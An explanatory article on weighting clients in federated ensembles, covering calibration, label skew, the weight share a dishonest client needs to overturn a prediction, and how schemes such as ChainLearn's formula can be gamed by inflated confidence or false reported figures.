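# Weighting clients in federated ensembles when some are dishonest: penalties for inflated confidence and irregular participation

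## What is a federated ensemble, and how can a dishonest client distort it?

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that stays with its owners. Usually, a server sends a model to the participants (the *clients*), each client trains it further on its own records and returns the changed parameters, and the server averages these into the next version of the shared model. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the name in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) later widened the definition and separated two settings. "Cross-device" learning runs on up to ten billion phones or sensors, and 5% or more of the devices in any round are expected to fail or drop out. "Cross-silo" learning joins roughly 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always reachable and which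 the server can identify individually.

### Combining predictions instead of parameters

Averaging parameters only makes sense if every client trains the same architecture, because each parameter in one network needs a counterpart in all the others. A clinic with one ordinary computer and a university hospital with a rack of graphics processors would both have to train a model small enough for the clinic's computer.

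A *federated ensemble* drops that requirement. Each client trains and keeps a model of its own choosing and uses it to answer queries, and the server combines the answers. *ChainLearn* (Sharma, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives each hospital one of three image networks, depending on its hardware. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) calls all such systems "federated inference" and treats ensembles that pool the outputs of several large language models as related.

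In a classification task, client i responds to an input x with a *probability vector* P_i(x), which holds one non-negative number per class and sums to one. The server gives the client a weight W_i and computes

P(x) = Σ W_i P_i(x) / Σ W_i

where both sums run over the clients that took part. The class with the largest entry is the ensemble's answer. Only the ratios between weights matter, so it is convenient to speak of a client's *weight share*: its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

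Three imaginary hospitals classify a photograph of a skin lesion as "harmless mole", "melanoma" or "other". Hospitals A and B have weight 2 and hospital C has weight 1. For the three classes in that order, A sends the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), B sends (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and C sends (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The weighted average for "harmless mole" is (2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.30 for "melanoma" and 0.16 for "other". The ensemble's prediction is therefore "harmless mole", although C's model gave "other" the highest probability.

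The gap between the two largest entries, here 0.24, is the *margin*. It shrinks quickly when clients disagree. Dhasade and colleagues construct an example in which one client is certain of class 1, another is certain of class 2, and a third is almost undecided between them. If the third sends (0.50, 0.47, 0.03), the equal-weight average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), and a change of one percentage point reverses the answer.

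### Confidence, calibration and honest disagreement

Weighting clients equally wastes information when some have better models than others. But the server often has no labelled data with which to identify the better models, so designers look for signs of quality in what the clients provide. The most obvious sign is *confidence*, the probability that a client gives to its top class, either for one input or on average.

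Confidence is informative only if it matches how often the client is right. That match is *calibration*. In the formulation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of a hundred predictions made at 0.8, about eighty should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts N predictions into bins B_1, …, B_M by confidence, and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

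ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a client makes 100 predictions. Of these, 60 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.92, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65, and 26 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.072.

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model scores as badly as an equally overconfident one. It also uses only the top entry of each vector, so a client can have a low ECE even if the other entries are badly wrong. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a stricter condition, under which every entry must match the observed frequency of its class, but uses the top-class version because it is more practical.

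Poor calibration is weak evidence of bad faith, because ordinary training produces it. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was on average far more confident than accurate on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, whereas a much older five-layer network was about as confident as it was accurate. Their explanation is that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence on them. However, a 2021 paper reports that some newer model families are both highly accurate and well calibrated. This variation complicates ensembles of mixed architectures, since honest clients may overstate their confidence by different amounts simply because they run different models.

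Honest clients also disagree because they see different cases. *Label skew* means that the classes occur with different frequencies in different clients' data. Suppose an image looks equally typical of disease a and disease b. A hospital where disease a is nine times as common as disease b should give disease a a probability of 0.9, and a hospital with the opposite mix should give it 0.1. Both hospitals are perfectly calibrated on their own patients, even though their predictions contradict each other. *CalFAT* (2022) proves more generally that if each class looks the same at every client but its frequency varies, and every client's classes cover the same range of inputs, then the correct class probabilities must differ between clients for some inputs.

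Definitions of label skew differ. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) holds the class probabilities for a given input fixed across clients and lets only the overall class frequencies vary, so two ideal models would agree on every image. The *CalFAT* definition seems to fit medicine better, because a disease tends to look much the same in two cities but be rarer in one. It also makes dishonest clients harder to catch by looking for outliers. *BOBA* (2022) reports that, in federated training, where clients send updates rather than predictions, existing defences against corrupt clients become biased and more vulnerable under label skew.

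### Error, exaggeration and sabotage

A confident wrong answer may come from an honest client. Lowering that client's weight can still improve the ensemble's accuracy, but there is no dishonesty to deter, and correcting the client's confidence may work better than penalising it. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's outputs with a single fitted parameter, was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

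An exaggerating client, by contrast, overstates its reliability because more weight can bring it a larger payment, credit within a consortium, or combined answers that suit its own patients. It has no interest in wrecking the ensemble, so it should stop exaggerating when exaggeration loses it more weight than it gains. Penalties are best suited to this kind of client.

A saboteur wants the ensemble to give a wrong answer, perhaps on only one query, so it may not care about losing weight afterwards. It can behave well for months to build up weight that it plans to use once. Against such a client, the size of the later penalty matters less than how much damage a client can do on a single query before anyone notices.

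Computer scientists group all of these under one worst-case category, the *Byzantine client*, a term from distributed computing. A Byzantine client may send anything, through fault or malice, and may collude with others. A guarantee that holds against Byzantine clients does not depend on why they misbehave, whereas a penalty works only on clients that want to avoid it.

### What a client controls

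Whatever its motives, a client can influence the ensemble through the probability vectors it sends, the figures it reports about itself, and its choice of when to take part. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future weighting schemes could penalise confidence inflation, suspicious calibration patterns and erratic participation. These penalties correspond fairly well to those three kinds of influence, with some overlap.

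*Confidence inflation* means stating more confidence than one's accuracy supports, and a client can do it in two ways. It can sharpen its prediction vectors, for example by sending 0.99 where its model computed 0.6. A sharpened vector still has non-negative entries that sum to one, so the server can't detect the change by checking for those properties. The client can also leave its predictions unchanged and overstate the average confidence in its report, which affects the answer only through the client's weight.

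Suspicious calibration mostly concerns the figures a client reports. A client might measure its expected calibration error (ECE) on cases it already knows to be easy, or make the number up. Sometimes the figure itself is implausible. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.8, its observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.045 on average through chance alone, so a client that keeps reporting an ECE near zero from samples of that size warrants checking. A single near-zero report would prove little, because a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly 40 of the 50 right about one time in seven.

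A dishonest client can also exploit the timing of its participation, which is easier to overlook. It may participate regularly while attendance increases its weight and misbehave later, or stay away whenever the server runs a test. It may also wait until few other clients are present, because the combination formula divides by the total weight of those taking part, so each absence raises the shares of the rest. Many absences are innocent, such as those caused by a flat phone battery.

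### When one client can change the answer

To measure how much a dishonest client can distort the ensemble's output, let s be the client's share of the total weight and Q the weighted average of all the other clients' vectors. The top class of Q is a, the runner-up is b, and the margin between them is m. If the client sends the vector v, the ensemble computes (1 − s)Q + sv.

Now let the client put all its probability on b. The entry for a becomes (1 − s)Q_a, and the entry for b becomes (1 − s)Q_b + s. Class b wins when s exceeds (1 − s)(Q_a − Q_b), or in other words when

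s / (1 − s) > m.

The client can do no better than this. Its entries must lie between zero and one, so it can raise any class relative to a by at most s, and b is the class that starts closest to a. Below the threshold, the client therefore cannot dislodge a, whatever it sends. A share of one tenth is enough to overturn margins below about 0.11, a share of one fifth overturns margins below 0.25, and a share of one third overturns margins below 0.5. A client with half the weight decides every query on which the others are not all certain of the same class.

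In the three-hospital example, suppose C wants the answer "melanoma". A and B together average (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a margin of 0.3. C's share is one fifth, so its ratio s/(1 − s) is 0.25, which is too small to overcome that margin. If C sends (0, 1, 0), the combination is (0.48, 0.44, 0.08) and the answer is still "mole". The ratio is C's weight divided by the weight of the others, so C needs a weight just over 1.2 to change the answer. If flattering reports about its own reliability raise C's weight from 1 to 2, the same vector produces (0.40, 0.53, 0.07) and the answer becomes "melanoma". C could also leave its weight at 1 and wait until A is absent. B alone has a margin of 0.1, so the same vector then produces (0.33, 0.60, 0.07).

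The same algebra shows how much influence a client that really does favour b gains by inflating its confidence. If its vector gives b an advantage of d over a, then b overtakes a when s × d / (1 − s) exceeds m. Suppose the client's honest vector gives 0.5 to b and 0.3 to a, so d = 0.2. If the client instead reports certainty in b, d rises to 1, which has the same effect on the contest between a and b as multiplying the client's weight by five.

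Colluding clients that send the same vector act as one client with their combined share. If all weights are equal and f of n clients collude, the ratio is f/(n − f). Dhasade and colleagues ran experiments with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupt, which gives 4/13, or about 0.31. In the stronger version of their "Strongest Inverted Attack", the attackers see the prediction the ensemble would have made if every client, including them, had answered honestly. They then put all their probability on its most probable incorrect class. This assumes they know the correct answer, which favors them. Under plain averaging, the attack reduced accuracy to 42.7% on CIFAR-10 (a ten-class set of photographs), 56.0% on CIFAR-100 and 72.6% on AG-News (a collection of news texts). When each attacker saw only its own model's output and had to guess the best target from that, accuracy was 59.8%, 72.8% and 81.4%, so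 agreeing on a target lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 17 percentage points.

A gradient search over the attackers' vectors did even more damage, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24.6%. The claim that no vector does more damage than one targeting the runner-up class applies to the runner-up in the honest clients' average. The attack as defined takes its target from an average that also includes the attackers' own uncorrupted predictions. The two runners-up can be different classes, which may account for part of the difference between the attack and the search.

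Label skew also made the attack more effective. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 62.5% with the mildest of three data splits to 44.5% with the most uneven. Some of this drop may reflect weaker models, but the same change of split lowered accuracy by only about five points under a crude attack, in which corrupt clients invert their own predictions without coordination. The stronger attack probably gains from skew because honest clients disagree more, which leaves smaller margins to overcome.

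From here on, we assume the usual threat model, in which up to f of the n clients are corrupt, may collude, and are not known to the server. Dhasade and colleagues require f to be less than n/2 and let the corrupt set change from one query to the next, so a client's past behaviour can't be used to predict whether it is corrupt now. Schemes that keep a reputation for each client need a milder threat model, in which the corrupt clients stay the same for a while.

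The limit f is a number of clients, whereas the takeover condition depends on their weight. Robust averaging also uses a number of clients, since it replaces the mean with a rule whose error stays bounded when up to f inputs are arbitrary. If all weights are equal, four corrupt clients out of 17 have 24% of the total weight. If each of the four triples its weight, their share rises to 48%, and they can overturn any margin below 0.92.

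## What happens when clients report their own reliability?

With equal weights, clients cannot change their share of the total by what they claim about themselves. Designers often prefer unequal weights anyway, mainly because of label skew. A hospital that has never seen a certain disease can only divide its probability among the diseases it knows, and its prediction may look as confident as an informed one. An equal-weight average counts this guess as much as the prediction of a hospital that treats the disease every week.

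### What confidence weights can gain

In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) measured how much unequal weights help. They used federated distillation, in which clients predict labels for a shared set of unlabelled examples, the server combines these predictions, and each client trains further on the result. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each of 20 clients saw only some of the ten classes. When each client saw two classes, only four clients on average had trained on any given class, and the other sixteen were guessing when they labelled examples of it.

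With equal weights, the clients' models reached an average test accuracy of 21.7%. "Uncertainty-weighted averaging", which gives more weight to clients that seem familiar with the input, raised this to 39.5%. With three classes per client, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 59.4%. The gain was smaller on Yahoo Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 56.5% with two topics per client.

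The advantage disappeared as the clients' data became more alike. When each client saw nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, equal weights scored 75.4% and the method scored 73.2%. A smoothed version of the method, which makes the weights more even, scored 75.0% and kept most of the gain under strong skew.

Kovalchuk and colleagues explain this pattern with a bound on the mean squared error of the combined prediction:

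error ≤ B² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)χ)

Here B is an upper bound on the systematic error of the weighted combination, σ² on the variance of the clients' individual errors, and ρ on the correlation between those errors. χ is the sum of the squared weight shares, averaged over inputs. It equals 1/20 for 20 equal weights and 1 if a single client gets all the weight. Even if every client is honest, averaging cancels independent errors best when the weights are equal, so concentrating weight on a few clients helps only if it reduces B² by more than it increases the other term.

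The server calculates these weights, but from material the clients supply. Each client runs its model on labelled examples it has set aside and fits a density model to the resulting logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The density model is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class the client knows. The client uploads the density model along with its predictions. For each input, the server computes the density of the client's logits under the client's own density model, a measure of how typical those logits are, and makes the client's weight proportional to it.

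Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute unreliable predictions to missing classes rather than dishonesty, and a dishonest client could easily exploit their method. The density at the centre of a Gaussian grows without limit as its standard deviations shrink. With ten classes, halving all ten standard deviations multiplies the density by 1,024. A client could therefore centre a very narrow Gaussian on one fixed set of logits, send those logits for every input, and take nearly all the weight on every query. The smoothing reduces the factor of 1,024 to about 5.7, but the client can halve the standard deviations again.

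### Asking clients for a score

In other recent systems, clients report their reliability directly. In *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), each client reports a confidence score for each class. The score combines the number of examples the client has, its uncertainty on a small validation set and, if it generates synthetic examples, an estimate of their quality. The server uses these scores to weight the clients' class summaries and model parameters. In *FedAgain* (2026), a method for identifying kidney stones in endoscope images, each client measures the shared model's error on its own validation data, and the client's trust weight depends on that error.

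How much a false score can gain depends on how the server uses it. Zhu and Kaggie (2025), in *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances*, reproduce a method called RHFL+, in which client k estimates the quality of its labels as one divided by its average loss. It multiplies this by a measure of how quickly it is learning and uploads the product, F_k. The server gives the client a raw weight of

1/(K − 1) + η × F_k / Σ|F_j|

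where K is the number of clients and η is a constant, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. One divided by the loss has no upper limit, so a liar can make F_k as large as it wants. But the server uses only the client's fraction of the total, which cannot exceed one if all the scores are positive. With four clients and η = 1, a liar whose score dwarfs the rest gets a raw weight of 4/3 against 1/3 for each of the others, or 57% of the total. A smaller η would limit the lie, but it would also limit what the ensemble gains from honest scores.

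### The ChainLearn formula

The *ChainLearn* system of Sharma and colleagues is the best case to study in detail, because its weights follow from a short published formula. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, calculates them, so every hospital can check the arithmetic. In each round, a hospital sends the contract a digital fingerprint of its model, the type of network it used and two figures about the model's reliability. The contract then computes

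W = min(M × C × (10000 − E) / 10000² + B, 15000)

B = min(500 × r, 2500)

The contract uses only whole numbers, so 10000 stands for 1. C is the client's average confidence and E is its expected calibration error (ECE), which the client calculates with ten bins. M is the capacity of the hospital's hardware, set at 8000 for "weak", 10000 for "medium" and 12000 for "strong". The same three classes determine which network the hospital trains. B is a participation bonus, and r is the number of rounds in which the hospital has taken part. Apart from the bonus and the scaling, the weight is capacity times confidence times one minus the calibration error.

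For example, a medium hospital with an average confidence of 0.8 and an ECE of 0.1 has a weight of 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7,200. After five rounds, the hospital also has the full bonus, which raises its weight to 9,700.

Only one of these inputs, r, comes from the contract's own records. The hospital reports C and E itself, and the contract cannot check them. The contract's owner enters the capacity class when the hospital registers. The hospital also signs the result of a speed test, but the signature proves who submitted the result, not that the hardware is that fast. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs as remedies.

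### What the experiments found

Sharma and colleagues simulated three hospitals on two sets of small medical images, PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays with or without pneumonia) and DermaMNIST (seven kinds of skin lesion). They used three levels of label skew and repeated each setting with five random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The last four rows show the results when one part of the weight formula is removed at a time.

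| Weights | Pneumonia, mild skew | Pneumonia, moderate | Pneumonia, severe | Derma, mild skew | Derma, moderate | Derma, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83.7 | 85.6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 57.4 |
| Full formula | 84.3 | 86.0 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 68.9 |
| Without capacity | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 68.0 |
| Without confidence | 84.3 | 86.1 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Without ECE | 84.2 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 58.6 |
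| Without bonus | 84.5 | 86.2 | 81.2 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 69.9 |

Under mild and moderate skew, the full formula beats equal weights by less than one percentage point. Under severe skew, it gains about 6 points on PneumoniaMNIST and more than 11 on DermaMNIST.

Most of the gain on DermaMNIST seems to come from the ECE factor. Without it, accuracy under severe skew falls from 68.9% to 58.6%, almost as low as with equal weights. But the standard deviation over the five seeds also rises, from 2 points to 20. If one seed lost 45 to 50 points and the other four stayed near 68%, the average and standard deviation would be about the same as those reported. The result for equal weights has the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Penalising poor calibration may therefore have prevented a large drop in accuracy in one seed and made little difference in the others. That would still be useful,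 but five seeds are too few to estimate how often such drops happen.

Removing the confidence factor changes accuracy by less than one point in every setting. Confidence is also one of the easiest figures to inflate, so on this evidence a designer could drop it with very little loss of accuracy and give clients one fewer figure to misreport.

The participation bonus looks worse. Removing it raises accuracy in five of the six settings, including from 78.5% to 81.2% on PneumoniaMNIST under severe skew. Under mild and moderate skew the differences are at most 0.2 points, and three of the four favour removing the bonus, although Sharma and colleagues write that it helps there. They attribute the harm under severe skew to hospitals whose models get worse in later rounds but keep their accumulated bonus. A simpler explanation may be that the bonus makes the hospitals' shares more equal, since equal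 weights did badly under severe skew. Every hospital seems to have attended every round in the main experiments, so all three had the same bonus, and adding the same amount to every weight moves the shares closer to equality.

In a separate run, the medium hospital attended only 80% of rounds and the strong one 60%. Accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST under severe skew rose to 87.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weak hospital, which was always present, had a smaller network that overfitted less on skewed data. If so, attendance happened to coincide with a better model here, but it need not elsewhere.

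Two features of the experiments limit what they can tell us about real hospitals. First, the smallest p-value in the comparison was 0.0625. This is the lowest value the two-sided version of the test can produce with five seeds, so even a method that won on every seed could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Second, C and E came from one half of the official test set, and the final evaluation used the other half. Real hospitals would measure C and E on their own patients, who may differ greatly from the cases the ensemble has to judge, so the reported figures were probably more informative in the simulation than they would be in practice.

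Even so, the best single hospital's model was more accurate than the weighted ensemble on PneumoniaMNIST. Its accuracy was 89% to 90% at all three levels of skew, and the ensemble's was lower at every level.

In the only attack with published results, the attacker claimed high hardware capacity, which entitled it to the largest network and the largest multiplier, but trained on only a tenth of its data. Sharma and colleagues ran this test with a single seed. In four of the six settings, the ensemble was more accurate when the attacker stayed in than when the contract rejected it. On PneumoniaMNIST under severe skew, the ensemble with the attacker was 15.4 points more accurate than the fully honest one. Sharma and colleagues defend the rejection as a way to enforce the rules, not to improve accuracy. Since this attacker had a badly trained model but did not try to mislead anyone, we can learn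 little from the test about deliberate sabotage.

### How much weight a lie can gain

Sharma and colleagues report no experiment in which a hospital lies about C or E. Their code repository does describe a scenario in which a hospital with a bad model claims maximum confidence and zero ECE, and they expect accuracy to fall. The effect on the weights can be calculated from the formula, but the calculations below are not theirs.

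A hospital that registers as strong, has taken part in at least five rounds, and claims a confidence of 1 and an ECE of 0 gets a weight of 12,000 + 2,500 = 14,500, the highest possible. The limit of 15,000, which Sharma and colleagues included to stop any one hospital from dominating, therefore never takes effect.

Suppose the other two hospitals are honest newcomers of medium capacity, each with a confidence of 0.8, an ECE of 0.1 and no bonus yet. Each has a weight of 7,200, so the liar has 14,500 of the total 28,900, or 50.2%. It can decide every query on its own, even if the other two are certain of the same class. Once the honest hospitals have earned the full bonus, each has a weight of 9,700 and the liar's share falls to 42.8%. It can still overturn any margin below 0.75. With three equal weights, it could overturn only margins below 0.5.

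Only part of this advantage comes from the false figures. A strong hospital with the full bonus that truthfully reported the same confidence and ECE as the other two would have a weight of 11,140, enough to overturn margins below 0.57. Lying about confidence and ECE raises that limit to 0.75.

Claiming perfection might attract attention, because a confidence of 1 with an ECE of 0 implies that every prediction was correct. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so any pair of reported figures implies that accuracy lies between C − E and C + E. A dishonest client could make a much more believable claim by reporting a confidence of 0.95 and an ECE of 0.02, which implies an accuracy of 93% to 97%. Its weight would be 13,672, only slightly lower than if it claimed perfection, and it could still overturn margins below 0.70.

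The formula at least limits how much a client can gain by lying, because C cannot exceed 1 and E cannot fall below 0. Once all hospitals have the full bonus, the most extreme liar has about one and a half times the weight of an honest hospital of the kind described above. Four such liars among 17 hospitals could overturn margins below 0.46, compared with 0.31 under equal weights. The scheme of Kovalchuk and colleagues has no such limit on what a client could gain by uploading narrow Gaussians.

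A false figure should also do less damage if the server can compare it with something else that the client sends. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) study federated training in which each client sends its current loss and a gradient, the direction in which it would change the shared model. A low reported loss raises the client's weight, and so does a gradient that agrees with the weighted combination of all the gradients. A malicious client can report any loss, but it also needs a gradient that fits with the rest. In a test on images of handwritten digits, 40% of the clients mounted an "inverse gradient attack", and the method consistently suppressed their weights. That attack worked through the gradients, so the test does not show how much a client could gain from a false loss alone.

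*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) goes further and avoids self-reported figures, on the grounds that clients can misrepresent them strategically, especially when payment depends on them. It calculates weights from a mathematical property of each client's model update. Clients still choose the updates they send, so lying is harder but not impossible. Neither method applies directly to a federated ensemble, because its clients send predictions rather than gradients or updates.

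### Why truthful figures are not enough

The *ChainLearn* formula would favour overconfident clients even if a trusted inspector measured C and E correctly for every client. A client can still exaggerate its confidence by sharpening its prediction vectors before the inspector measures them.

Take a client that is right with probability a and always gives its top class the same probability C, where C is at least a. All its predictions fall into one bin, so its ECE is C − a. Leaving aside capacity and the bonus, its weight is

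C × (1 − (C − a)) = C(1 − C + a)

A calibrated client sets C = a and scores a. The overconfident client's advantage over it is

C(1 − C + a) − a = (C − a)(1 − C)

which is positive for every C between a and 1. The advantage is largest halfway between them, at C = (1 + a)/2. If a = 0.7, honesty scores 0.70, a confidence of 0.85 scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and complete certainty scores 0.70 again.

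The formula rewards overconfidence because it multiplies the two factors. If an honest client slightly raises its reported confidence, the first factor rises and the second falls by the same amount. But the second factor starts at 1 and the first at only a, so the rise increases the product more than the fall reduces it. A proper scoring rule avoids this flaw because, by definition, it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs.

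Clients with less accurate models can gain more by exaggerating. At an accuracy of 0.7, the best exaggeration adds about 3% to this part of the weight. At 0.5 it adds 12.5%, and at 0.3, which can be better than chance with seven classes, it adds 41%.

Reporting complete certainty is the more worrying choice. In a two-class task, a client with an accuracy of 0.7 that sends (1, 0) instead of the honest (0.7, 0.3) has two and a half times as much influence on the answer. Its weight stays the same because the calibration penalty exactly cancels the gain from its higher confidence.

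Accurate reports can also give a high score to a client that has learned nothing. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients have the same diagnosis, and its model ignores the image and sends (0.8, 0.2) every time. On the hospital's own patients, the model is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of zero. The hospital scores 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the honest medium hospital in the earlier example. The experiments of Sharma and colleagues would not show this problem clearly, because their C and E values did not come from each hospital's own patients.

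The contract also adds the bonus regardless of how good the model is, which raises the weight of the worst models by the largest proportion. A weak hospital with a confidence of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.5 has a weight of 2,000 without the bonus and 4,500 with it. The bonus reaches its maximum after five rounds and never declines, so a client can attend five times, stay away for months, and return with the full 2,500 for the round in which it wants to cheat. The penalties for erratic participation that Sharma and colleagues leave to future work would have to reduce the bonus a client has already built up, or at least withhold it while the client is away.

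### An older version of the same lie

Clients could lie about their own value long before anyone weighted them by confidence. In standard federated averaging, a client's weight depends on how many training examples it has, and the server has to trust the number the client reports. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) called exploiting this trust a "weight attack". An attacker can either claim a normal amount of data when it has very little, or claim far more than any other client. They tested only the first kind, because an unusually large claim would look suspicious.

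In Shi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, honest clients had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but the server gave all 20 clients the same weight. When eight of the clients were attackers, they held 2.6% of the images but 40% of the weight. Against two defences, Multi-Krum and FABA, the attack reduced accuracy by about 20%, whereas two common forms of sabotage, flipping the training labels and reversing the updates, reduced it by only 2% to 5%. Both defences discard updates that lie far from the others, but a client that trains honestly on too little data does not necessarily produce such an update.

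With ten attackers, accuracy under both defences fell to about 20%. Two other defences did better, but their accuracy was still about 10% lower than in a run without attackers. One of them, Zeno, scores each update on a small validation set that the server holds.

Accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat even if the server had known the true dataset sizes and weighted every client correctly, because the clients had only 30,800 images in total in the run with eight attackers, compared with 50,000 in the run without attackers. Shi and colleagues do not describe a run with correct weights, so we can't separate the effect of the false claims from that of having less data.

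As a remedy, they proposed that, besides dataset size, servers should consider model quality, computing resources and past behaviour. *ChainLearn*'s formula includes a measure of each, but a hospital can exaggerate its model quality and hardware as easily as the attackers in 2021 exaggerated the size of their datasets.

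## Does penalising poor calibration stop confidence inflation?

A server that eventually receives the correct labels doesn't need clients to report their own calibration. For example, if a biopsy provides the diagnosis for every skin-lesion query within a few weeks, the server can then score each client's predictions itself. A client can no longer invent its expected calibration error (ECE), but it can still choose its predictions to improve its score.

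### What a low calibration error leaves out

Suppose 70% of the lesions in a two-class task are harmless. One client ignores the image and always gives "harmless" a probability of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, like that of the earlier hospital that sent (0.8, 0.2) for every patient. A better-informed client gives "harmless" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the lesions in those two groups are harmless 85% and 15% of the time. This client is right 85% of the time, but it is slightly overconfident and has an ECE of 0.05.

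A penalty based only on ECE would favour the client that doesn't use the image. The *Brier score* favours the informed client instead. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the lesion is harmless, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better. The constant client scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the informed client scores 0.85 × 0.1² + 0.15 × 0.9² = 0.13.

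ECE can also miss inflated confidence, which the penalty is supposed to catch. For example, a client might answer 100 two-class queries. On 80 easy ones its top class is right with probability 0.98, and on 20 hard ones with probability 0.58. If it always reports a confidence of 0.9, it looks perfectly calibrated, because its expected accuracy is also (80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.58) / 100 = 0.9. But on the hard queries, its top class now leads the other class by 0.8 instead of 0.16, which has the same effect as multiplying its weight by five. It loses a little influence on the easy queries, where the other clients probably agree with it anyway.

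Blending confidences in this way cannot raise a client's ECE, whatever the labels are. If the client replaces every confidence with its average confidence, all its predictions fall into one bin, where overconfidence on some queries cancels underconfidence on others. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves the same result for the other standard measures of calibration, including newer ones that don't use bins.

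### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

The constant client has to know that 70% of lesions are harmless, so a change in the mix of cases could expose it. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can become as well calibrated as it likes on any sequence of outcomes, provided it can choose its forecasts partly at random. Without randomness, an adversary who knew the forecaster's method could keep it miscalibrated by producing a 1 whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise.

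Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can keep its calibration error small without knowing how the outcomes are chosen. They fix the number of rounds, restrict forecasts to 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, and treat forecasting as a zero-sum game against an adversary who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, it could calculate the probability of each next outcome and round it to the nearest permitted value, which would keep its calibration error small over enough rounds. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster with a good reply to every strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them.

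This can take a long time. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original algorithm guarantees a total error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, which means an ECE of order T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.1 after a thousand queries and 0.01 after a million. In a consortium with a few hundred labelled cases, a client that repeats the base rate is the more realistic concern.

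The server could make the test harder by checking calibration separately on different subsets of the queries. In Foster and Vohra's example, the outcomes repeat the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, on the odd rounds and on the even rounds, but it fails badly on the rounds that follow two zeros, where the outcome is always 1. But for any countable list of such checks, an ignorant forecaster has a method that eventually passes them all.

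*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends this result beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of rounds and, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes any forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among such tests is itself such a test. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that some tests defeat ignorant forecasters, but these tests need predictions contingent on data nobody has yet observed. A server that sees only one prediction per query doesn't have those contingent predictions.

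These theorems are less discouraging for a federated ensemble than they sound, because they concern a test that must pass or fail one forecaster without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. A server with several clients can instead compare how well they predicted the same cases, and the constant client in the first example clearly does worse by that measure.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

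Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises the expected value of the measure, at least approximately, by reporting them. They show that ECE is not truthful using outcomes that come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads differs from 50 by about four on average, so the honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.013.

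A strategic forecaster can reduce this to zero. If the coin gives a 1, it forecasts 0.5 again on the next round, which it knows will be a 0. If the coin gives a 0, it waits and forecasts 0.5 on the round it knows will be a 1. Exactly half of its 0.5 forecasts are then followed by a 1, but it has hidden its knowledge on 100 rounds and doubled its Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

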